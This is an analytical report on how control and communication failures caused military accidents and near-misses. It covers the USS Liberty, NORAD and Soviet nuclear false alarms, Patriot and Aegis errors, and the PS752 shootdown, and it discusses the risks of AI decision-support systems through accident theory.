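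Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, meaning whoever or whatever is in charge of a process, gives commands, receives feedback and relies on a model of what the process is doing. Accidents happen when that control is inadequate. The controller may fail to give a necessary command, give an unsafe one, give the right one too early or too late, or stop it too soon. Often this happens because the controller's model no longer matches reality. The same reasoning applies to organisations. Before a ferry capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987, different people had decided on the ship's design, the harbour, the loading and the timetable. Each decision made some sense by itself, but nobody was in a position to see their combined effect.

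A strike that hits the wrong building because a database entry is out of date is an accident of the same kind. Leveson would ask who was responsible for checking that the entry still described the building, and what information they would have needed to discover that it did not.

Leveson is more optimistic than Perrow because engineers can change how parts interact. If they divide the hundred parts, which have 4,950 possible pairs, into ten groups of ten and join each pair of groups through a single connection, 450 pairs remain within the groups and 45 between them, a tenth of the original number. Air traffic control works in roughly this way. The reduction depends on the groups staying separate, and a shared power supply or database can link them without anyone noticing. Separation also makes systems slower and less efficient, as Leveson and colleagues admit, and the purpose of CJADC2 is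 to remove barriers between systems. Another limitation of her model is that after an accident, an investigator can nearly always find some control that was inadequate. The model is most useful when engineers apply it beforehand, but they must still think of the dangerous interaction or at least its consequences, as shipbuilders do when they provide lifeboats without foreseeing every cause of sinking.

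### The order that did not reach USS Liberty

A communication network with very little automation had many of these problems in June 1967. War had broken out between Israel and Egypt, and USS Liberty, a lightly armed American ship that collected signals intelligence, was sailing to the eastern Mediterranean. Its orders let it come as close as 12.5 nautical miles to Egypt. On 5 June the US Sixth Fleet told its ships to stay at least 100 miles from the fighting countries. Liberty joined the fleet on 7 June, but nobody extended the order to it.

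The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Report of the JCS Fact Finding Team* (1967) and a 1971 report by a House of Representatives subcommittee both trace what happened when Washington tried to move the USS *Liberty*. Part of the subcommittee's report appears in *Remember the Liberty*, a National Security Agency reprint. All times here are Greenwich Mean Time.

At 22:41 on 7 June, the Joint Chiefs' staff handed the Pentagon's communications station a message that would have kept the ship 20 miles from Egypt and 15 from Israel. The main copy sat there for more than 14 hours. By 23:50 the staff had decided to keep the ship 100 miles away, and an officer telephoned US naval headquarters in London to save time. London's policy was to move ships on a spoken order only if an admiral or general gave it or there was proof that a written order existed. A senior officer there therefore told his staff to wait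 for the written order's reference number, and they asked European Command in Germany to get it. Meanwhile, Washington telephoned a different duty officer at European Command and told him that London had promised to act. The two duty officers, who worked on separate floors, talked and concluded that they had nothing left to do. London waited about three hours for European Command to call.

The written order went out at 01:10 on 8 June. A Pentagon clerk sent Liberty's copy to the Philippines, apparently because most messages for naval task forces went to the Pacific. Staff at the station there noticed the error and readdressed the message to Morocco within an hour. The message went back through the Pentagon, where clerks misread the address code and sent it to the NSA in Maryland, where staff filed it.

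European Command sent a confirmation by two routes as a precaution. A relay station in Germany lost one copy. On the other route, Liberty's copy took more than two and a half hours to travel from an Army station at Asmara, in present-day Eritrea, to a Navy station within a mile of it. The message would have been little use to the ship anyway, because it told London to carry out the Joint Chiefs' order but didn't repeat the distance, and the ship had never received that order. The House subcommittee found that the Navy broadcast the message at 16:46, hours after the attack, while the Joint Chiefs' team puts the broadcast at 10:59, before the attack. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Attack on USS Liberty (AGTR-5)* supports the earlier time, since it describes the ship receiving a message of this kind shortly before the attack.

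The Sixth Fleet acknowledged the 100-mile order shortly before 05:00. Its staff had a message for Liberty ready by 06:30, but the officer who had to release it was busy preparing a press briefing that the Secretary of Defense had ordered. The message left the flagship at 10:35, and the Army station at Asmara sent it to Greece by mistake. Israeli aircraft attacked Liberty at 12:10 and torpedo boats followed, killing 34 of the crew in all. Israel said the attack was a mistake and apologised. The Navy broadcast the fleet's order to Liberty at 15:25.

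The fleet's delay alone may have been decisive. Liberty was about 13 miles from the coast when the aircraft arrived, and she had recently been making 16.5 knots. At that speed she would have needed a little over five hours to get 100 miles from the coast, so the order had to reach her by about 07:00. The fleet had the order two hours earlier but did not pass it on by voice radio.

Congestion caused many of the other delays. Message traffic in the Mediterranean had almost doubled in a week, and senders marked their messages as more urgent to get them through, which slowed the urgent queue as well. A service that transcribed foreign broadcasts sent 610 messages to naval headquarters in London over six days, 54 percent of them at one of the two highest priorities. The fleet's order to Liberty waited more than an hour behind eight other messages. The ship's position report of 7 June also took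 over 15 hours to reach the fleet, and earlier reports arrived late or were misfiled. Nobody worried, because the ship had warned that its reports might be delayed. As a result, headquarters thought it was almost a day behind its real position.

Perrow's theory only partly fits this case. The congestion, the routing rules and London's demand for proof combined in a way nobody planned. But the network was slow, and people had many hours to correct its errors. The deadline was tight, and nobody in the chain knew when it was. High-reliability researchers could point to understaffed stations and to clerks with only a year or two of service. They would have more trouble with the number of backups. Washington and its subordinates sent five messages, made several telephone calls and held a teletype conference. Yet most of the messages depended on the same crowded network, and the Joint Chiefs' two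 messages both went to the Philippines because of the same assumption.

Leveson's model explains the most, because the right command came too late, the feedback was out of date and two headquarters each thought that the other was responsible. London's demand for written proof was a sensible protection against false orders. The Joint Chiefs' team recommended modernising message handling, and suggested automatic scanners and data processing to remove clerical errors. Those changes would probably have stopped Liberty's copies from going to the Philippines, but they would not have settled whether London or European Command had to act.

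### Three kinds of complexity that AI adds

In *Technology and tactics*, Assaad and Williams (2026) apply this kind of reasoning to a government deciding whether to use force. The two engineers, from the Australian National University, imagine a decision-support system with three sets of AI models. The first monitors sensor networks for departures from peacetime activity. The second searches intelligence, news reports and transcripts for anything unusual. Both feed a threat analysis that goes to the leader and to the third set of models, which recommends what to do.

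Interactive and nonlinear complexity is close to Perrow's idea. An error in one model can spread to the others, and its effects may appear far from its source. In the imagined system, a false sign of attack would shape both the threat analysis and the recommended response. Because the recommendation would be based on the analysis, a leader could not treat their agreement as further evidence of an attack.

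Assaad and Williams use "software complexity" to refer to models that learn from data and give probable answers by calculations that people cannot easily follow. When a result is surprising, an official may be unable to tell an error from a rare but real event. A warning system can mistakenly warn of an attack even though, as Assaad and Williams note, such a system's behaviour stays within its purpose and capabilities. The models that track an adversary's movements have also learned from peacetime data, and nobody can test them properly on a future war before it starts.

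Dynamic complexity comes from speed and scale. AI systems change faster than safety rules do, and their data come from many places with different delays. A recommendation may combine a satellite image from a minute ago with a report from yesterday, much as headquarters in 1967 based its plans on a ship's old position. Rapid change is a particular problem for the high-reliability approach, because the organisations La Porte studied had stable technology that their staff understood almost completely. A headquarters that replaces its models every few months cannot build up that kind of knowledge.

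Assaad and Williams argue from a hypothetical system and report no experiment. They know of no AI decision-support system that governments use directly in deciding whether to go to war, although AI already contributes to those decisions through intelligence work. They also treat the contested reports about Israel's Lavender as established fact. Human staffs mix old and new information too, and no computer model was involved when officers lost track of Liberty. Software could at least show the age of every report behind a recommendation, if its designers build this in and the sensors record the time correctly.

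## What have false alarms in nuclear warning systems shown?

Missile warning was one of the first military tasks to depend on networked computers, and declassified American records describe several errors in the warning system almost minute by minute. Around 1980, satellites and radars sent data to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD's computers analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts: the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, an alternate centre in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles.

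The system's main protection was a rule that two different kinds of sensor should agree. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch, and radars detect the missile itself some minutes later. Few faults or natural events trigger both, since a hot spot on the ground gives a radar nothing to track and falling space debris has no burning motor. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, calls this rule "dual phenomenology". The satellites and one type of radar also sent their data straight to all four posts, so officers could compare NORAD's conclusions with part of the evidence behind them.

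When a warning came in, duty officers at the four posts discussed it in a missile display conference. If the threat looked possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers, and forces began taking steps to survive an attack. Only a missile attack conference would include the president, and nobody had called one by October 1980, when the senators reported.

### Test data on the live screens

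On 9 November 1979, staff at Cheyenne Mountain were testing new warning software by simulating a third world war on a backup system that should have been off-line, according to the U.S. Space Force. The test software somehow sent the simulated missiles to NORAD's live display, and the computers automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Newspapers blamed someone who had loaded the wrong tape, and UPI (2019) repeated this, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that account a distortion.

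On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a White House file, contains Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Jimmy Carter. Brown wrote that within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon saw that their direct feeds contradicted the display. The satellites were working and had detected no launches, and the radars had found no missiles. A threat assessment conference concluded in under six minutes that there was no attack. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because it counts up to NORAD's formal assessment. By then, ten fighters had taken off, as had the aircraft from which the president was to command a nuclear war, though he was not on board.

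Sources disagree about how the nuclear forces responded. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) describes missile crews on their highest alert and bomber crews boarding their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been involved and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown was closer to the events, but he was defending his own department.

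He assured Carter that a repeat was impossible because a new rule barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without first warning everyone concerned. Four months later, test data was mistaken for real data twice in two days, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March 1980, the computer at a new radar station treated a simulated missile as a real one. On 6 March, a switch at a satellite ground station in Australia was set to the wrong position during a test. Staff recognised both errors at once, and no forces moved. On the second day, 72 hours' notice of the test and an open telephone line helped them do so. NORAD eventually moved its software testing to a separate site, which cost $16 million according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

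### A chip that wrote twos

NORAD checked its lines to the other posts by constantly sending them messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May and June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own display took its data by another route, so NORAD could not see the false warnings it was sending.

The first burst, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, and nobody acted on it. The next came at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, when SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines and, seconds later, 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but in under two minutes SAC had still ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another of Brown's memos to Carter, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles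 after six minutes, and the Pentagon's display showed 200 after twelve, then 220 that had supposedly all landed already.

Officers at every post soon decided that the data were wrong because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different posts saw different numbers. SAC could not verify everything itself, because most of the false missiles it saw were attributed to northern radars whose data reached it only through NORAD. But it could check the satellites directly and check with others by telephone.

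According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew that there was no attack. But the start of the conference led Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off, even though NORAD's commander had by then confirmed that there was no threat. The president's emergency aircraft had also taxied into position for take-off, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to Brown. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first false display.

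Engineers then added a software trap to catch the error. On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The error came back, the trap missed it, and SAC's crews started their engines again for a 17-minute alert. Afterwards NORAD changed the line-check messages so that they no longer looked like an attack warning, and gave its staff a display of what they were sending. Until then SAC's duty officer had to alert the crews at any sign of attack. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980) records a new rule that SAC would wait until NORAD expressed at least medium confidence in the warning or direct sensor data supported it.

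The alarm of 3 June probably also gave rise to a famous story in the memoirs of Robert Gates, a later defence secretary. In Gates's account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive places the call in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) places it on 3 June 1980. The June date fits better because the November alarm came in mid-morning, Washington time, and SAC's June display showed 200 missiles followed by 2,020.

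### What one alarm is worth

Even a good sensor will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, that a sensor detects 99 percent of attacks, and that it gives one false alarm per 1,000 days. Over 100,000 days there would be, on average, one attack and 100 false alarms. When the sensor sounds, the chance of a real attack is therefore about 1 percent. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

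P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

If a second sensor has the same figures and its errors are independent of the first's, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days, a period in which there would be about ten attacks. If both sound, the chance of a real attack rises to about 91 percent. If the second sensor is working and stays silent, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. Officers were in roughly this position in November 1979 and June 1980, when a display indicated an attack but the satellites did not detect one.

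The second sensor adds almost nothing if it shares the first one's data path. If a computer that handles both readings produces a false warning, the two readings will agree, and the chance of a real attack stays at about 1 percent. Even rare shared faults make agreement much weaker evidence. If one false alarm in a hundred comes from a fault that affects both sensors, the chance of an attack when they agree falls from 91 percent to 47 percent. If one in ten does, it falls to 9 percent.

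Nobody knows the real daily chance of an attack, and it changes with events. If a crisis raised it to 1 in 1,000, a single alarm from the same sensor would mean about a 50 percent chance that an attack was under way, so a false alarm from a faulty chip would be much more convincing than in calmer times.

American officers discussed possible warnings far more often than once in 1,000 days. The published totals for 1977 to 1984 count two kinds of missile display conference:

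| Year | Routine conferences | Conferences on a possible threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 |
| 1984 | 2,988 | 153 |
| Total | 20,784 | 1,152 |

The larger total includes routine conferences on harmless heat sources, launches that threatened nobody and even changes in a sensor's position, so it is misleading to quote it as a count of false alarms, as people sometimes do. Conferences on possible threats took place every two and a half days on average, and very few led to anything more. Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences between January 1979 and June 1980. GAO adds a fifth, for 6 June, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, says the alarm stayed below that level.

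Other official counts are much lower. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960. Three months later, a computer error at a radar site led to a threat assessment call, which Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, described as the third that year. The two men were evidently counting different things. NORAD kept no record of computer and communications errors before June 1980, although its spokesmen thought there were two or three a year.

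### Five missiles and one rocket

There is less evidence about Soviet and Russian alarms. Moscow has published nothing like Brown's memos, and most of what outsiders know about the alarm of September 1983 comes from interviews that the duty officer gave years later.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September, in a bunker south of Moscow, the computers of a new satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a Minuteman missile, and then four more. The system rated the warning as highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. By his own account, he took about five minutes to decide and was far from certain. He thought that nobody would start a war with "only five missiles" (quoted in Kimball), and he knew that the system was new and unproven. Ground radars, which could detect missiles only once they rose above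 the horizon, later found nothing. No public record shows Soviet forces going on alert.

Investigators blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflected from high clouds. The satellites watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rocket's flame would stand out against the darkness of space. That night the sun, the clouds and a satellite lined up so that the reflections resembled flames.

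Three weeks before the alarm, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that in 1983 senior Soviet figures feared a Western first strike, to varying degrees. A secret 1990 American review, quoted in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". Anyone who feared a first strike had reason to take the alarm more seriously than Petrov did.

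His argument from the number of missiles would also have failed on other occasions. The simulation that appeared on American screens in 1979 showed a full-scale attack, and in 1995 Russian officers worried about a single missile. On 25 January that year, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. To Russian radar operators it looked like a missile fired from an American submarine, possibly to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

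The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, a portable terminal for consulting commanders and authorising a launch, for the first time. According to Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer who studied both countries' nuclear command, Russian officers kept tracking the rocket and established after about eight minutes that it was heading out to sea. How close Russia came to a decision is uncertain, and Yeltsin, who was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya, had reason to present himself as firmly in command.

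The radar worked correctly in 1995, and a satellite would have too, because the rocket was real. Using two kinds of sensor protects against a fault or a misleading signal in one of them, but it cannot distinguish a research rocket from a weapon. A similar problem had caused one of the American threat assessment conferences. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that a Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands on 14 March 1980, Washington time, included a missile whose possible paths covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. In both cases officers needed to know where the rocket was going or what it was for.

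### Fifty missiles out of contact

Links that carry orders can also fail, even when nobody thinks an attack is coming. On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles, a ninth of the American land-based force, for about 45 minutes. Five underground launch centres shared the missiles and took turns querying them. One centre's computer began sending queries out of turn and disrupted the others, so the crews had to take the centres off-line and restart them. The Air Force traced the fault to a badly fitted circuit card.

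Having five centres was supposed to ensure that the loss of one would not matter. But all five used the same network, so one computer could disrupt them all in a common-cause failure. The Air Force said that it could still have launched the missiles from an aircraft. Blair was more worried that, for most of an hour, the crews could not have seen whether somebody else was trying to launch them.

### Good checks or good luck?

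Brown told Carter in 1979 that the warning system "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". Hart and Goldwater concluded much the same about the alarms of June 1980, finding that the electronics were wrong, people recognised the error, and the country was never close to war. The records support them on a central point: American officers could identify the false data without relying on intuition, because designers had given them direct links to some of the sensors. The precaution of starting bombers' engines was also easy to reverse. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, points out that the precautions of 1980 were mild compared with SAC's practice in the 1950s and 1960s of keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air.

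GAO was less reassured and told Congress in 1985 that American forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Scott Sagan, whose history of near-accidents supports Perrow's normal accident theory, objects that the same errors could have had worse results if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. He also thinks officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape to avoid admitting that the system had deeper faults. The history of the repairs supports him, since Brown's rule against mixing test data with real data failed within four months and the software trap of June 1980 failed within three days. After the first alarm, Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

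Some officers avoided a larger alarm by departing from procedure. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon indicated with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off the coast. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, wrote that the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have started a higher-level call with Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted impact time was passing. Odom, who was on the line, wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". Hart and Goldwater later attributed the alarm to a rocket body falling from orbit, although Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, had reported two days after the alarm that this explanation looked increasingly unlikely.

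In November 1979 and June 1980, planned checks exposed the error, and applying them did not take an exceptional person. The outcome in October 1979 and September 1983 depended more on who was on duty. If Petrov had reported an attack in September 1983, war would still not have followed automatically. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a decision to retaliate would have required confirmation from several systems. But his superiors would have had only minutes to obtain it, at a time when many of them half expected an attack.

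People who learn to distrust the display can dismiss a real warning. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would have this effect on officers. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" at the command posts even after everyone knew that the data were wrong, and they doubted whether the staff could have handled a real attack that began during the confusion.

The well-documented American alarms of 1979 and 1980 were also comparatively easy to resolve. None came during a direct confrontation with the Soviet Union, and in the two largest the fault lay in computers between the sensors and the screens, so officers could bypass it. According to the National Security Archive, false warnings occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but NORAD did not begin to network its sensors until ten years later. No public record describes a networked warning system that showed the same false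 attack through two kinds of sensor during a crisis, when its operators would have had the most reason to believe it.

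## What have automated air-defence systems shown about errors under time pressure?

Air-defence crews often have less time than the officers who dealt with the nuclear false alarms, and they fire the weapons themselves. They also face real attacks far more often. They may lose the ship or base they are protecting if they wait for certainty, or destroy a friendly aircraft or an airliner if they fire too soon.

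### From an echo to a launch

*Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) divides air defence into four steps: sensing a target, communicating, engaging it and assessing the result. In the US Army's Patriot system, a battery has a radar, eight launchers, a control station and radios that link it to other units. A computer turns the radar's echoes into tracks and classifies each object as an aircraft or some type of missile, largely by how it flies.

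According to MIT Technology Review, the crew sits in a closed cabin and sees the computer's classifications as icons on a screen. If the computer has classified an aircraft as a missile, the crew sees a missile icon. Depending on the mode, the operators must either approve each launch (a human in the loop) or step in to prevent one (a human on the loop).

The main protection for friendly aircraft is a radio exchange called identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery sends a coded challenge, and equipment on the aircraft answers automatically. A correct answer is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is only weak evidence that it is hostile, because the equipment may be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code, and airliners don't carry military codes. A crew that expects an attack can still easily take silence as a sign of an enemy.

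### A third of a second at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery meant to protect the area never fired at the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

When the radar first detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would be a moment later and examined only that part of the sky, called the range gate. If the object appeared there, the computer confirmed it as a Scud and tracked it. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time. The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, which the computer converted into seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The computer's registers stored only 24 bits,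 so the number was cut short and every tenth of a second came out about 0.0000000954 seconds too small.

The battery had been running for over 100 hours. A hundred hours contain 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second, so the total error was:

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 s ≈ 0.343 s

GAO converts this into a range-gate shift of 687 metres, which implies a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the lower speed that GAO gives elsewhere, 3,750 miles per hour, the shift would be about 575 metres. Either shift would have put the missile far outside the gate. Israeli data showed that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. The Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent, which would take about 20 hours because the error grew steadily.

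The Patriot's slow clock became dangerous after programmers added a more accurate time conversion to only some parts of the software, as Skeel explains in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*. Tracking depends on the time between two radar readings, and the errors in the two nearly cancel if both times are converted the same way. With the partial change, the computer subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the errors no longer cancelled.

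The Scud's flight left the crew no time to find the fault in the Patriot's software, but the Army had two weeks. It received the Israeli data on 11 February and released corrected software on the 16th, but the software did not reach Dhahran until the 26th, the day after the attack. On the 21st the Army warned Patriot users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Officials assumed that nobody ran a battery that long, because its designers had expected it to move often and operate for only a few hours in one place. They did not use the Israeli data to calculate how long a battery could safely run, which was about 20 hours. Crews could have reset the clock by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

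American commanders had also chosen not to attach data recorders to their Patriots, because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The Israelis used them, which is how they found the problem. An automatic warning about how long the system had been running might have saved the barracks, although analysts have disputed how many Scuds the Patriots destroyed even when they did fire. Less automation would not have helped, because nobody can aim by hand at a missile flying at five times the speed of sound.

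### Two allied aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq twelve years later, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft that their computers had classified as missiles. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. The system had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Both crew members died. The second was a US Navy F/A-18, classified as a ballistic missile and shot down on 2 April. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

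The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found several causes. The military IFF system "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the support to fix it. Links between air-defence systems were also weak, so a battery could be "very much alone", with little information from other radars. Finally, the Patriot operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

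These numbers make even a rare mistake important. If the computers misclassified one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile, they would show about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the "missiles" on the screens would be friendly aircraft. The same error rate would matter much less if there were hundreds of missiles and few friendly flights. Most nuclear warnings are false for the same reason, although Patriot crews did sometimes face real attacks.

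The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to reach battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They challenged the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, got no answer and had about a minute to decide. They believed the object was heading towards them. According to the inquiry, if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it turned.

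The Register (2004) reports that the British defence minister described the crew as inexperienced and "heavily reliant on technology to make decisions". Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports on an Army briefing that found a related weakness in training. Patriot officers had practised mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had become less skilled at following all the other aircraft around them. The briefing also called for a way to let air-defence controllers talk directly to pilots.

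Too much trust in the computer may not fully explain why the air-defence crew shot down the Tornado, because it is not clear what a more sceptical crew could have done with its doubts. American officers rejected false nuclear warnings in 1979 and 1980 because they could check the satellites directly. The air-defence crew had a faulty means of identification and a poor connection to anyone with better information, so its only real protection against a mistake was to wait.

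The board recommended more operator control. It also judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Eight of the nine attempted interceptions succeeded, the ninth probably did, and none of the targeted missiles caused damage or deaths. A slower system would have risked letting some of them through.

### The climbing airliner

The evidence suggests that too much trust in a computer did not cause the USS Vincennes disaster, although the case is often cited as another example. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. About seven minutes later the ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board.

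The Vincennes had Aegis, the US Navy's most advanced combat system, which merged radar tracks and controlled the ship's missiles. Navy investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty later found from its recordings that the airliner had climbed normally to about 12,000 feet while transmitting a civilian code. Yet crew members had reported that it was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. An operator had reported a military code that the crew associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. The investigators thought he had probably left his IFF equipment pointed at the airport and picked up a military aircraft there.

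Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. Meanwhile, his ship was turning sharply in a gun battle, and the aircraft did not answer radio warnings. One officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, but others kept reporting a descending fighter.

Aegis had the aircraft's correct height but had not identified it as an airliner. There is no good evidence that the crew read the height, saw that it was increasing and rejected it, although some people conclude that they distrusted a machine that had the right answer. Fogarty's team thought it more likely that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how people read the data.

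The displays made such a mistake easier. The large screens in front of the captain showed the aircraft's position and course but not its height. An operator had to compare successive height readings on a small numerical display to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Later analysts identified a change of track number as another possible cause. Aegis had replaced the airliner's original number after comparing tracks with another ship, and the old number had passed to an American aircraft that was descending far away. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen that aircraft's data instead of the airliner's.

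The captain of USS Sides, a frigate nearby, was following the same track and also suspected a fighter, but he judged that it was no threat. He was not in a gun battle, and he noticed that the aircraft was not emitting the radar signals an attacker would use. This makes stress a more convincing explanation than the machine alone, though one ship's calmer judgement is not a controlled comparison. A display with an arrow showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending would have been cheap and might have helped. Letting Aegis fire by itself might not have helped, because somebody would first have had to decide what it should do about an unidentified aircraft that was approaching and not answering.

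### Helicopters that the controllers knew about

Human checks can also fail when people have more time. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. An AWACS, a radar aircraft whose crew controls other aircraft and warns them of threats, was flying nearby to prevent this kind of mistake.

GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) reviews the Air Force's investigation. The AWACS crew knew that the Black Hawks had entered the area, but the fighter pilots did not. The pilots twice reported unknown contacts to the AWACS crew. Nobody told the pilots that friendly helicopters were there, although the AWACS had electronic information about friendly aircraft near the contacts. The helicopter crews could not hear these exchanges because they were on a different radio frequency.

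The F-15s also challenged the helicopters electronically and got no reliable answer. The president of the Air Force's accident board blamed this on the Black Hawks using the wrong code. GAO disagreed because, with the settings the F-15 pilots described, some of their challenges should have received an answer whatever the code was. An Air Force analysis could not explain why those challenges went unanswered.

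The pilots then tried to identify the helicopters by sight. Each made a single pass, at a speed, height and distance that made him unlikely to see their markings. The lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hinds, a Soviet-built type whose weapons resembled the Black Hawks' external fuel tanks. He asked his wingman to confirm, but the wingman had been unable to identify the helicopters and did not say so. Each pilot then fired one missile.

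About eight minutes had passed since the first radar contact, and the slow helicopters threatened nobody. Officials told GAO that the operation's rules were meant to slow such encounters to give staff time to check. A senior officer aboard the AWACS had the authority to stop the attack, but the pilots had not reported to him as the rules required. About a week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order from an officer in that position to break off an interception. Officials also described an intense rivalry between the F-15 and F-16 pilots, and one official thought it might have encouraged haste.

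Afterwards the military made hundreds of changes, such as adding helicopter flight times to the daily list of flights. Automatically sharing the AWACS picture with the fighters might have helped more than a third human check, because several people were already responsible for catching the error, and each could take someone else's silence as a sign that there was none.

### A radar turned the wrong way

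On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing 176 people. Hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, and its air-defence crews were expecting retaliation. The government had not closed the airspace, and several other airliners had already taken off from the same airport that morning.

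Iran's Civil Aviation Organization attributes the disaster to a series of errors by the crew of a mobile missile launcher. After moving the launcher, they did not realign its radar with north, so its directions were wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore appeared to be approaching Tehran from the south-west. The operator reported the target, but his message never reached the command post. He had orders not to fire without permission, but he fired anyway, and fired again about 30 seconds later.

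By this account, about 45 seconds passed between detection and the first launch. A Revolutionary Guard general had earlier said that the operator had ten seconds to decide. The evidence comes mostly from Iran, which shot down the aircraft and for three days denied doing so. A Canadian government team found no sign that the attack was premeditated but considered Iran's explanation incomplete.

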